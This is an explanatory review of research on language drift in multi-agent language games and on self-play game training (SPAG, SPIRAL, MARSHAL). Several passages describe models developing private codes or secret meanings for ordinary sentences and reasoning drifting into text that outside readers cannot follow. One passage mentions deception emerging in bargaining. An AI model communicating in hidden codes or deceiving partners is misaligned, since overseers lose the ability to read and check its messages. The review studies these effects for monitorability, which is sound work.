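If both players swap the meanings of their words in the same way, their choices and scores stay the same. Three words can be assigned to three meanings in six ways, and ten words to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways. All of these codes score equally well, and English is only one of them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this for a game in which one model describes something and another reconstructs it from the description. So even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an outside reader would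 understand the descriptions.

So far this shows only that nothing holds the players to English. A pair that already spoke it perfectly would gain nothing by leaving. But real players start out making mistakes, and Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out how a pair can build on them. In their simplest game, the speaker sees a triangle or a square and tells the listener to push a red or a blue button. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker uses the correct English phrase, and $q$ the probability that the listener does what the phrase means. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so the success rate is

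$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The slope of $J$ is $2q-1$ in the direction of $p$ and $2p-1$ in the direction of $q$. If $p$ starts at 0.3 and $q$ at 0.6, the pair initially succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and the slopes are +0.2 for the speaker and −0.4 for the listener. The speaker begins to move towards English, but the listener moves away from it twice as fast. Once $q$ drops below 0.5, the speaker also moves away from English, and both $p$ and $q$ fall to 0, where the meanings are fully swapped and the score is perfect. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $p+q$ starts below 1. A listener that understands English better than chance can therefore learn to get it backwards if its partner speaks it badly enough.

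Drift can also raise the score directly. If a listener doesn't need "the" and "of", a speaker can use the space for something more informative.

### Translation as a game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation, because nobody knows exactly what a player should have said. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem by turning translation into a game. One small network translates a French picture caption into English, and another translates that English into German. Both are rewarded for good German. The captions also exist in English, so Lee and colleagues could compare the first network's English with what a person had written, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation overlaps with a reference.

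| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Game, with the first translator frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Game score only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Game score plus fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Game score plus fluency and picture match | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the game score was the only training signal, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost 15. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times, but the second network still produced the German for "man". In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 captions that should have had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the words.

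The fluency bonus in the table is the probability that a separate language model, trained here on Wikipedia text, assigns to the English message. It makes the messages more like English without making them true. Lee and colleagues imagine a speaker who wants to convey two elephants and a lion but sends the fluent sentence "democracy is a political system". Their other bonus therefore uses a model that matches captions to pictures to reward messages that fit the picture the caption describes. Without the fluency bonus, it improved the English only slightly, to a score of 14.2.

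Neither bonus lowered the task score. The German improved, probably because the bonuses left the two networks fewer strange codes to try. Freezing the first translator stopped drift completely, but the German scored about 2 points lower than in the unrestricted game and more than 5 points lower than with both bonuses. The main drawback of the bonuses is that they need extra material, and many games don't come with a picture for every message.

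### Copying the teacher, but not for long

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that needs no pictures. The method draws on research into how human languages evolve, where each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. Regular patterns survive this more easily than odd exceptions. The method copies a "student" model to create a "teacher", which plays the game for a while and probably drifts a little. The teacher then writes a set of messages, the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps, and the process starts again from the new student.

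They first tried it on artificial objects with five properties, each of which has five possible values and a correct word for every value. With $N$ objects that the players haven't trained on, the scores are

$$\text{language} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\,[\,s(o)_i = L(o)_i\,], \qquad \text{task} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\,[\,r(s(o))_i = o_i\,]$$

Here $L(o)$ is the correct message, $s(o)$ is the speaker's message, and $r$ is the listener's reconstruction of the object. A bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. By these measures, the players who swapped "hat" and "ball" have a task score of 100 per cent and a language score of 33 per cent. The networks began at around 65 per cent on both. Plain game training raised both scores but raised the language score less, so the listener reconstructed some objects correctly from incorrect messages. The student–teacher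 method scored higher than plain game training on both measures.

In the translation game, ordinary game training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The student–teacher method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score about where it started, so here too the remedy didn't lower the task score. But the method has to be kept up, because the English collapsed when Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and went on with ordinary game training.

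The main competing method was close to the one Lewis and colleagues had used, and mixed game training with imitation of human text. With a small weight on imitation, the German nearly matched the student–teacher result but the English drifted. With larger weights, the English was up to 1.2 points better than under the student–teacher method, but the German was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the mixed method's English also collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. More weight on imitation only delayed the collapse, and lowered the task score as well. The collapse came as the two kinds of training began to push the model in opposite directions. Mixing human text into the teacher's training, while the student still imitated the teacher, prevented the collapse at about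 the same task score.

### Fluent, true and still misleading

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene. The paper distinguishes three kinds of drift, including structural and semantic drift. *Structural drift* affects grammar and fluency, as in "it is camping camping", and a language model can detect it by giving the message a low probability. *Semantic drift* affects what words mean, as when one speaker wrote "tree" for the ground. A model that also takes the picture as input can detect this in much the same way.

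*Pragmatic drift* is harder to notice. Suppose Mike has a hat in both scenes and the speaker sends "Mike has a hat". The sentence is grammatical and true, but a person can only guess which scene the speaker means. The trained listener picks the right one because the pair has come to use the sentence for some other difference, perhaps the colour of the hat. Lazaridou and colleagues measure this drift by how much better the speaker does with its training partner than with people. In one experiment, the speaker could choose only among captions written by people, which ruled out bad grammar and false statements. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the partner was right 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When training also adjusted how both players processed the images, the partner's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

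Their remedy is *reranking*. They freeze a model that has learned to caption pictures, use it to generate 20 captions, and train a small extra component to pick one. The best version picks partly by estimating which scene a listener would choose. People understood it 86 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the captioning model alone. With its training partner it reached 83 per cent. Players who invented a code from scratch reached 98 per cent with each other, but people who were given that code scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Reranking therefore loses 15 points for a designer who cares only about the score inside the game. A reranker also can't send a sentence that the captioning model never generated, which could be a serious limit in games that call for new ideas.

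### Penalties for leaving the original model

The most widely used remedy subtracts a penalty from the score when a message becomes more probable than it was under the original model:

$$R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(m \mid s)}{\pi_0(m \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before game training, $m$ is the message, $s$ is what the speaker has seen, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The average of the logarithm over messages is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

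In the hat game, the penalty breaks the tie between English and the swapped code. Suppose the original speaker called a hat "hat" 90 per cent of the time and "ball" 5 per cent. A speaker that now always says "hat" gets a penalty of $0.1\beta$, and one that always says "ball" gets $3\beta$. Since both codes win every round, even a tiny penalty favours English. If the drifted code wins more often than English, the penalty has to be larger to favour English, and it then lowers the task score.

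Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model on the game score with and without such a penalty. The penalty made the messages much more fluent and raised people's success from 62 to 69 per cent, while the score with the training partner fell from 82 to 79. People still did worse than with the captioning model before any game training. This may be partly because the penalty does little to prevent pragmatic drift. "Mike has a hat" was already a likely caption, so a speaker can give it a secret meaning with almost no penalty.

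Freezing the listener, as Lewis and colleagues did, deals with this more directly, because a frozen listener can't adapt to new uses of words. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the penalised speaker against a frozen listener, people's success rose to 75 per cent. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) states that a fixed listener largely prevents this kind of drift, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks.

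### One listener, several games

Jacob and colleagues let the listener keep learning and give it several speakers, each with a different game. For example, a second speaker could play a version of the button game in which the triangle now calls for blue and the square for red. If the two speakers start with the same habits, any bad habit pulls the listener equally hard in opposite directions in the two games, so the effects cancel. The listener keeps its slight preference for English long enough for both speakers to adapt to it. Jacob and colleagues prove that in this very simple setting, a listener that starts better than chance never ends up with swapped meanings.

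They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one network gives orders in English and another moves the troops. The network giving orders could only choose among 500 sentences written by people, so the grammar couldn't drift, but the meanings could. After ordinary training on wins and losses, an order to build swordsmen sometimes produced spearmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the misunderstanding was an advantage. Training on three versions of the rules, in which the troops had different strengths, reduced such errors by about a third. It also helped the network that moves the troops work with an unfamiliar commander. When the commander had only learned to imitate people, that network won 61 per cent of its games, compared with 48 per cent after ordinary training.

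Whether training on several versions of the rules lowers the win rate depends on how one counts the training. With equal practice on each version, models trained on several versions won more games than models trained on one in three of four comparisons, but they played three times as many training games in total. When the models trained on one version played the same total, they won more in three of the four comparisons, for example 87 per cent against 76 per cent on the original rules.

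### Bargaining with a large pretrained model

All of these players were small networks that had learned little beyond their own task. Liao and colleagues returned to the bargaining game in 2024 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on an enormous amount of human text. They gave it only the rules, with no example dialogues, and trained it in up to ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and was then trained to imitate the dialogues in which a player had scored above average. The set-up did not penalise departures from English.

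GPT-3.5 still wrote ordinary English after training. When each player kept its own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against another copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. When the players shared their points, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with another copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. Inconsistent messages, such as offers of items that didn't exist, fell from about a quarter of the total to around 5 per cent. Lewis and colleagues had seen deception appear during training, but here the model became more accurate about its own values, even when the players' interests were partly opposed.

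These gains are large, but they started from a very low base. Mostly, the model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, not to bargain shrewdly. Before training, it reached a valid deal with itself in only 7 per cent of games, compared with more than 90 per cent afterwards. In the games with people that ended in a deal, further training didn't raise scores.

The language also changed in milder ways. Dialogues became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary when players had separate points, but grew much longer when points were shared. In the shared game, people sometimes missed a deal because they hadn't read a long message to the end, and scores with people also began to fall before the tenth round. Vocabulary grew under shared points, which may not be typical. *CORE* (2025), a study of conversations between language models, found that models used a narrower vocabulary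 when they talked to copies of themselves, and even fewer different words when they cooperated.

The zero-sum version failed. The model got better at reaching deals with itself, but in early trials it routinely failed to reach them with people, and it didn't improve against GPT-4. (Bargaining later became one of the three zero-sum training games in SPIRAL.) For the versions that worked, Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for a private code to develop, or that better language models resist drift. They also suggest that a model trained on text by millions of people may, when it plays itself, behave more like many different partners than like two copies of one player. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

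### Do large models still drift?

Denamganaï tested a description game between copies of a pretrained model. One copy reads a vector of numbers from inside a language model and explains it in English, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation. The score is how close the rebuilt vector comes to the original. The small networks drifted in almost the same kind of game. To check for a private code, Denamganaï gave the explanations to a reader from a different pair. For the pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, that reader did as well as the original partner. For the pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original partner did better on some of the tests, a sign that this pair had conventions of its own. Neither pair's explanations helped much in telling a true account of a conversation from a similar false one, so a shared language doesn't guarantee an informative message.

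Language drifts further when a model writes only for itself. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning but are scored only on the final answer. It describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero switching between English and Chinese, and passages of apparent nonsense in the reasoning of leading models. Removing these passages can make the answers worse, so the models seem to use them. A milder example is the style of Anthropic's models that some users call "Claudish", in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge.

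Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths, either on worked solutions to imitate or on scores for their answers. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed where it was heading. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after training on scores, even among versions with similar accuracy. Copies trained in the same way from different random seeds also had trouble following each other's reasoning, so each run had drifted differently. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, showed almost no extra drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning something truly new, which is plausible but rests on three small models and one set of problems.

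Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the best score a model can reach. This may be less of a problem for KL penalties than it sounds, because the proof depends heavily on how drift is defined. They measure it as the KL divergence between human language and the model's, over answers as well as reasoning. People make mistakes, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer has drifted infinitely far by this measure, even if it explains itself in perfect English. They accept that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a good score requires in practice, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally.

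When DeepSeek's developers rewarded R1-Zero's successor for sticking to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but its results got somewhat worse. Recent methods such as *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) still use KL terms. But none of these studies trained a large model on a two-player game with and without the KL penalty and then tested both versions with people, as Lazaridou and colleagues did with small models. It is therefore still unclear how well the penalty protects a large model's English.

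Another option is to make the listener more like a person. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a pretrained speaker to describe objects to a model that predicts where a human listener would look as the words arrive. The speaker earns reward for guiding the listener's gaze as well as for the result of the search, and its descriptions fit the situation much better than those of a speaker trained on the result alone.

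## Noughts and crosses, poker and bargaining: the SPIRAL experiments

Bargaining and description games were mostly meant to produce a model that could bargain or describe things. SPIRAL and related experiments instead use games to improve a model's other abilities. Skill at noughts and crosses has little use in itself, so success here means *transfer*, or improvement on tasks that were not part of the training games. These tasks are mostly maths and science questions.

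### Practice at Adversarial Taboo

The forerunner is SPAG, a method that a team at Tencent presented in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. It uses Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to lure a defender into saying a secret word before the defender can guess it. A game lasts at most five turns. A program decides the result by searching the defender's messages for the word, so no judge is needed. The secret words come from a list of 50,000 common English words, so the games cover a wide range of topics.

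The two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, so the team had GPT-4 play against itself with 30,000 of the words and trained the models to imitate the winners. Self-play then ran in three rounds. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played both roles, and the team trained the model on the winner's messages from the stored games. This is *offline* training, because the model learns from games that an older version of it played. When the team also used messages that had done worse than expected, training became unstable and damaged the model's general ability. As further protection, the team added a KL penalty and some ordinary instruction-following examples.

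LLaMA-2's average over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6, but only part of that gain came from self-play. Imitating GPT-4 raised the average to 50.2, and further training on the ordinary instruction examples, without self-play, raised it to 51.2, which leaves about 1.4 points attributable to self-play. By the same comparison, self-play added about 1 point to Baichuan-2's average, though that model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

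Training on other word games gave worse results than Adversarial Taboo. LLaMA-2 scored 47.8 after training on Twenty Questions, which was lower than its starting score. The imitation stage caused the drop, and self-play reversed part of it. After training on a city-guessing game, the model scored 48.8. The team attribute the difference to the competition in Adversarial Taboo, but they also suspect that the city game covers too few topics, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

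### One model in both seats

Liu and colleagues published SPIRAL in June 2025 and have since revised it. They dropped the imitation stage and trained on three text games. In noughts and crosses, both players can see the whole board. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card, the third stays out of play, and the players can check, bet, call or fold. In the bargaining game, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each player values differently. A good trade can leave both better off, but SPIRAL records only a win, a loss or a draw.

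One model plays both seats, and a prompt tells it which seat it is in. At each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move, and a program reads the move and updates the game. The model is rewarded only at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. A policy-gradient update then trains the model on both won and lost games, and the updated model plays the next batch. This is *online* training, so the opponent improves whenever the model does. A run consisted of 400 updates with 128 samples each and took about 25 hours on eight high-end processors for a model with 4 billion parameters.

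SPIRAL has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Leaving out this penalty would be risky in a description game, where the players could develop a private code. The risk is lower in SPIRAL because the players mostly exchange moves in a fixed format and, with opposed interests, have little reason to develop such a code.

### A separate baseline for each seat

One seat is often better than the other. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the score for each seat in each game, and call the method *role-conditioned advantage estimation*:

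$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $G$ is the game, $p$ is the seat, $R_p$ is the final score of the player in that seat and $b_{G,p}$ is the baseline. $A_{G,p}$ is the weight the update gives to that player's messages. SPIRAL sets $\alpha$ to 0.95, so the baseline moves 5 per cent of the way towards each new score.

If the first player wins 70 per cent of the games and loses the rest, its average score is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and the second player's is −0.4.

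| Seat | Baseline | Weight of a win | Weight of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Second player | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

A win from the better seat is unremarkable, so it gets a small weight, and a loss from that seat gets a large one. (The algorithm updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes all of these weights 5 per cent smaller and changes nothing else.)

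A single baseline for both seats would have no effect in a zero-sum game, because the two players' scores always average 0. The first player's messages would then get an average push of +0.4 regardless of their quality. This push cancels out over a very large number of games but adds noise in a small batch.

### When the written reasoning disappears

Without the separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. In one run, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and a whole reply could be just the move "bet". Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". Accuracy on maths fell from 35 to 12 per cent, and the score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44 to 40. With the baselines, the reasoning settled at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the general reasoning score rose from 40 to 47.

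SPIRAL gives different times for the collapse in reasoning. According to its introduction, models abandon reasoning after 200 steps, but its results section puts this within the first 100. In an appendix, the maths score falls at around step 150 and the gradient disappears some time after step 200. A gradual decline could account for most of these differences. But the appendix also has the maths score falling exactly when the reasoning stops, which would be around step 150, not 100 or 200. The safest reading is that the models stopped reasoning at some point in the first half of the run.

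The cause is also less clear than the remedy. Liu and colleagues blame noisy updates, but in the example above the baselines reduce the average squared weight only from 1 to 0.84. In a normal self-play run, they found that the first player's share of wins rose from 43 to 62 per cent, and even 62 per cent implies a reduction of only about 6 per cent. These shares are averages over several games, and the effect could be much larger in a single lopsided game. Still, a modest cut in noise doesn't seem quite enough to explain why one run works and another is ruined.

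The score didn't prevent the collapse because the program reads only the move, so the rules never required the reasoning that the designers hoped to improve. Kuhn poker also has so few situations that a model can probably learn a passable move for each one without writing anything first.

### What the games improved

Liu and colleagues tested each model on eight benchmarks: six sets of maths problems, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects). For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games won by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model.

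| Model | Before | Imitating 25,000 games | SPIRAL, three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models that gained 8 to 10.5 points were all base models, which had not yet been through ordinary post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through it, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. The result for the smallest model is fairly reliable, since it averaged 44.5, plus or minus half a point, over three runs with different random seeds.

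Practice at Kuhn poker alone produced most of the improvement, taking the 4-billion-parameter model to a benchmark score of 43.4, against 41.3 for noughts and crosses and 40.0 for bargaining. Training on all three games reached 44.5, but noughts and crosses plus poker reached only 41.3. Liu and colleagues describe the games as combining "synergistically", but the benchmark scores don't support so strong a claim, since adding noughts and crosses to poker lowered the score by about 2 points and adding bargaining then raised it by about 3.

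The model also became much better at the games, but it could barely play them at first. Before training, its games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Noughts and crosses can't be won in fewer than five, so most of these games probably ended with an illegal or unreadable move. At that stage, it won 17.5 per cent of its noughts and crosses games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 per cent. After 128 updates, the average game lasted 7.6 moves, so much of the early training must have gone into learning to finish a game. Across six different games against Gemini, the SPIRAL model won 59.5 per cent, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no practice at these games won 57.6 per cent.

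Harder versions of the games provide better evidence of skill at play. The SPIRAL model had practised poker with three cards. With five, it scored 50.1 per cent, compared with 28.6 for the model trained on Qwen3-32B's games and 21.9 for the untrained model. In noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, the same models scored 27.3, 17.8 and 5.5 per cent respectively.

To explain the transfer to maths, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. One habit was working out expected values. For example, a player holding the jack against a bet should fold, because folding loses 1 chip and calling is certain to lose 2. This kind of calculation appeared in 78 per cent of the late poker games but only 28 per cent of the maths solutions. Working case by case appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Liu and colleagues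 call this near-perfect transfer, but similar percentages don't show that the habit in maths came from poker, and a model can learn to write "Case 1" without reasoning any better. In their showcase example, the model has to round three ages from the history of the universe to the nearest power of ten. The late solution is divided into three cases and marked fully correct, although two of its answers, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten.

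### Random and fixed opponents

Whether poker practice improved reasoning depended on the opponent. Liu and colleagues trained the model on poker alone, replacing its second copy with other players. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved for a while and then levelled off. Its final benchmark averages were 29.6 and 33.4, both below the 34.0 it had before training, while self-play reached 43.4.

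They explain this as exploitation. A fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses, and a model that finds one can keep winning without learning anything else. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 per cent at step 16 to 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. That rise alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because the self-play model's win rate against a version of Gemini rose just as steeply, from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent, and Liu and colleagues count that as progress. Better evidence is that the fixed-opponent model's benchmark scores fell while its win rate rose. A fixed opponent also causes trouble at the start, because a model that loses every game has nothing to learn from, whereas a copy of itself is never too strong or too weak.

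Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, found something similar with a different training method. A model that practised noughts and crosses against a fixed expert beat the self-play model at that game, but did worse at Connect Four, a similar game on a larger board. A model trained the same way on Kuhn poker scored exactly zero in all five other games, including a second form of poker. They describe this as overfitting to one opponent. The zeros suggest that the model may also have stopped producing usable moves.

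### Why winning half the games proves little

During self-play, Liu and colleagues had the model play the version of itself from 16 updates earlier. It won 52.3 per cent of these games near the start of training, 51.7 per cent in the middle and 50.9 per cent near the end. They take the steady rate as a sign that the challenge keeps pace with the model. That is fair, but the rate doesn't show whether the model improved. Two equally skilled players each win about half their games whether they are bad or expert, so a model that learned nothing for 400 updates would produce almost the same numbers.

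The small excess over 50 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that the model improved over the whole run, because skill often isn't a single scale. If it were, an edge of 51.6 per cent every 16 updates would add up, and the final model would beat the first one more than 80 per cent of the time. But suppose a model learns rock, paper, scissors by finding the best reply to its previous version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, and after three updates it is back to rock, even though each version beats the one before it in every game. A player that picks each move at random a third of the time can't be exploited, yet it wins only half of its decided games against every opponent.

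Poker has the same structure. If a player bluffs too often, the opponent should call more. Once the opponent calls a lot, bluffing stops being profitable, and the player should bet only on good cards. The opponent should then fold more, which makes bluffing profitable again. Self-play could repeat this cycle for a long time, with both players adapting sensibly at every step.

The Pig Dice results show how much a win rate depends on the opponent. In Pig Dice, a player collects points by rolling a die as many times as they like, but loses that turn's points if they roll a 1. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist on each of their three games, then tested all three on Pig Dice.

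| Specialist | Against the other two specialists | Against Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Noughts and crosses | 56.7% | 97.6% |
| Bargaining | 1.1% | 98.6% |

The three look equally strong against Gemini, but the bargaining specialist almost never beats the other two. The most likely explanation is that Gemini plays this game so badly that any model able to follow the rules beats it. Consistent with this, the untrained model won 0.2 per cent of its games and the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6 per cent.

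One remedy is to test a model against outsiders and many of its earlier versions, including old ones. SPAG did some of this by playing attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, and the defenders improved with each round. Such cross-play tests are also useful for debaters. Another remedy is to train against a varied population, as AlphaGo did with its own earlier versions. SPIRAL's opponent is always the current model, so it has no such protection against cycling through strategies without improving overall.

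*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured these effects on a much larger scale. The players were small neural networks rather than language models, and the game was Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. In a tournament of 50 agents, every pair played 500 games. In 15 per cent of all possible trios from the top 20, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, the figure would be 25 per cent, so the ranking is informative, but no single ranking can match all the pairwise results. When the top 20 met again for 2,000 games per pair, one agent came second by total games won but lost 11 of its 19 match-ups.

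The experiment also makes the case against fixed opponents less clear. Ananda Kumar trained two sets of agents the same way, except that one set had to play at least 40 per cent of its games against fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of itself.

| Measure | No minimum | At least 40% fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against a rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
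| Average win rate of two language models against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Average place among the 20 best agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The agents that kept playing fixed opponents did better against all the outsiders and worse against other trained agents. Each recipe had only one random seed, so this is suggestive at most. It doesn't contradict the SPIRAL result, because Liu and colleagues used a single fixed opponent and nothing else. Fixed opponents may be useful in a mixture even if training against them alone works poorly.

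### Adding a cooperative game

All of SPIRAL's games are zero-sum. Yuan and colleagues kept noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker but replaced bargaining with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other limited hints about what to play. Both players get +1 whenever either plays a card successfully, up to 4. Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length.

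Points arrive during a game of Hanabi, so there is no need to wait for the end to decide which turns were good. Yuan and colleagues credit each turn with the points that come from then on:

$$R_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r_j, \qquad A_k = R_k - \text{mean}(R)$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, and the mean covers all turns in the batch from the same seat. If the pair plays cards successfully at turns 2 and 5, turn 1 gets credit for 2 points, turn 3 for 1 point, and turn 6 for none, because both cards were played before it. When Yuan and colleagues gave every turn the same credit instead, the model trained on noughts and crosses scored 19.1 rather than 29.8 on a larger version of Hanabi.

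They also tested the separate baselines for each seat by removing them. This hurt the poker specialist most, and its score from the first seat in a larger form of poker fell from 63.9 to 35.7. The Hanabi specialist lost only 2 or 3 points at its own game and the larger version. The theory of the baselines predicts this, because both players share the points in Hanabi, so the two seats have similar averages and separate baselines hardly differ from a common one.

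Yuan and colleagues then tested transfer with one copy of the model answering alone, and with several copies in each of two systems. The copies debate an answer in MAD and work on it together in AutoGen. The numbers are averages over seven maths and question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Alone | Debating (MAD) | Cooperating (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
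| MARSHAL, noughts and crosses only | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| MARSHAL, poker only | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, Hanabi only | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, all three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Adding Hanabi didn't help when the model worked alone, where SPIRAL did slightly better. When copies of the model had to interact, it gave an advantage of about 2 to 2.5 points over SPIRAL. Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork. The results in the table fit the claim about debate but don't quite fit the one about teamwork, because poker, which is entirely competitive, helped in AutoGen exactly as much as Hanabi did. The largest gain on any one benchmark in these two systems, 10 points on the AIME maths competition, amounts to three more problems solved out of 30.

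They also examined why debates failed, and found fewer cases in which a model ignored the other side or strayed from the task. One of their examples of success is less reassuring, because a model in the "negative" seat notes its role and sets out to find a different answer and convince the judge. Knowing that you move second is useful in noughts and crosses, but a model's seat in a debate about a sum has nothing to do with which answer is right.

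### New skills or old ones?

The most serious doubt about all these results is whether the games teach the model anything. A base model's training data already includes an enormous amount of mathematics, but the model often fails to use the ability it has. Almost any training that makes it write tidy, step-by-step answers might therefore raise its scores.

There is a precedent in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answer. The model already often reasoned in computer code, which is associated with better answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used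 code from about 65 per cent to over 90.

According to a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because the training algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the old probability. If it is 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, but a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 per cent. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model already did most of the time.

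Several papers suggest that memory explains the result instead. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also mostly vanished on newer problems, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of training learned from the same answers and the same random rewards, but the results differed. Some property of the learner must therefore matter, though it is not yet known which.

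SPIRAL's results partly fit this pattern. The largest gains went to Qwen base models, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little. Simply imitating a larger model's games produced more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement. Ordinary training on 12,000 maths problems raised that model's score to 46.0, only 1.5 points higher than the games did. A few hundred updates on poker and noughts and crosses improved maths nearly as much as training on maths did, so both may be bringing out much the same abilities.

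Liu and colleagues answer with their control experiments. Playing against a random opponent, which they argue resembles training on random rewards, caused a collapse. Training against fixed opponents taught the model the same game and format, but the benchmark scores still fell. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any practice with the game would be enough. It doesn't show that the skills are new, because a well-matched opponent might just be better at drawing out old ones. A random opponent also isn't the same as a random reward, since good play still wins more often. The direct test would be to keep self-play but decide the winner by coin toss, which Liu and colleagues don't report doing.

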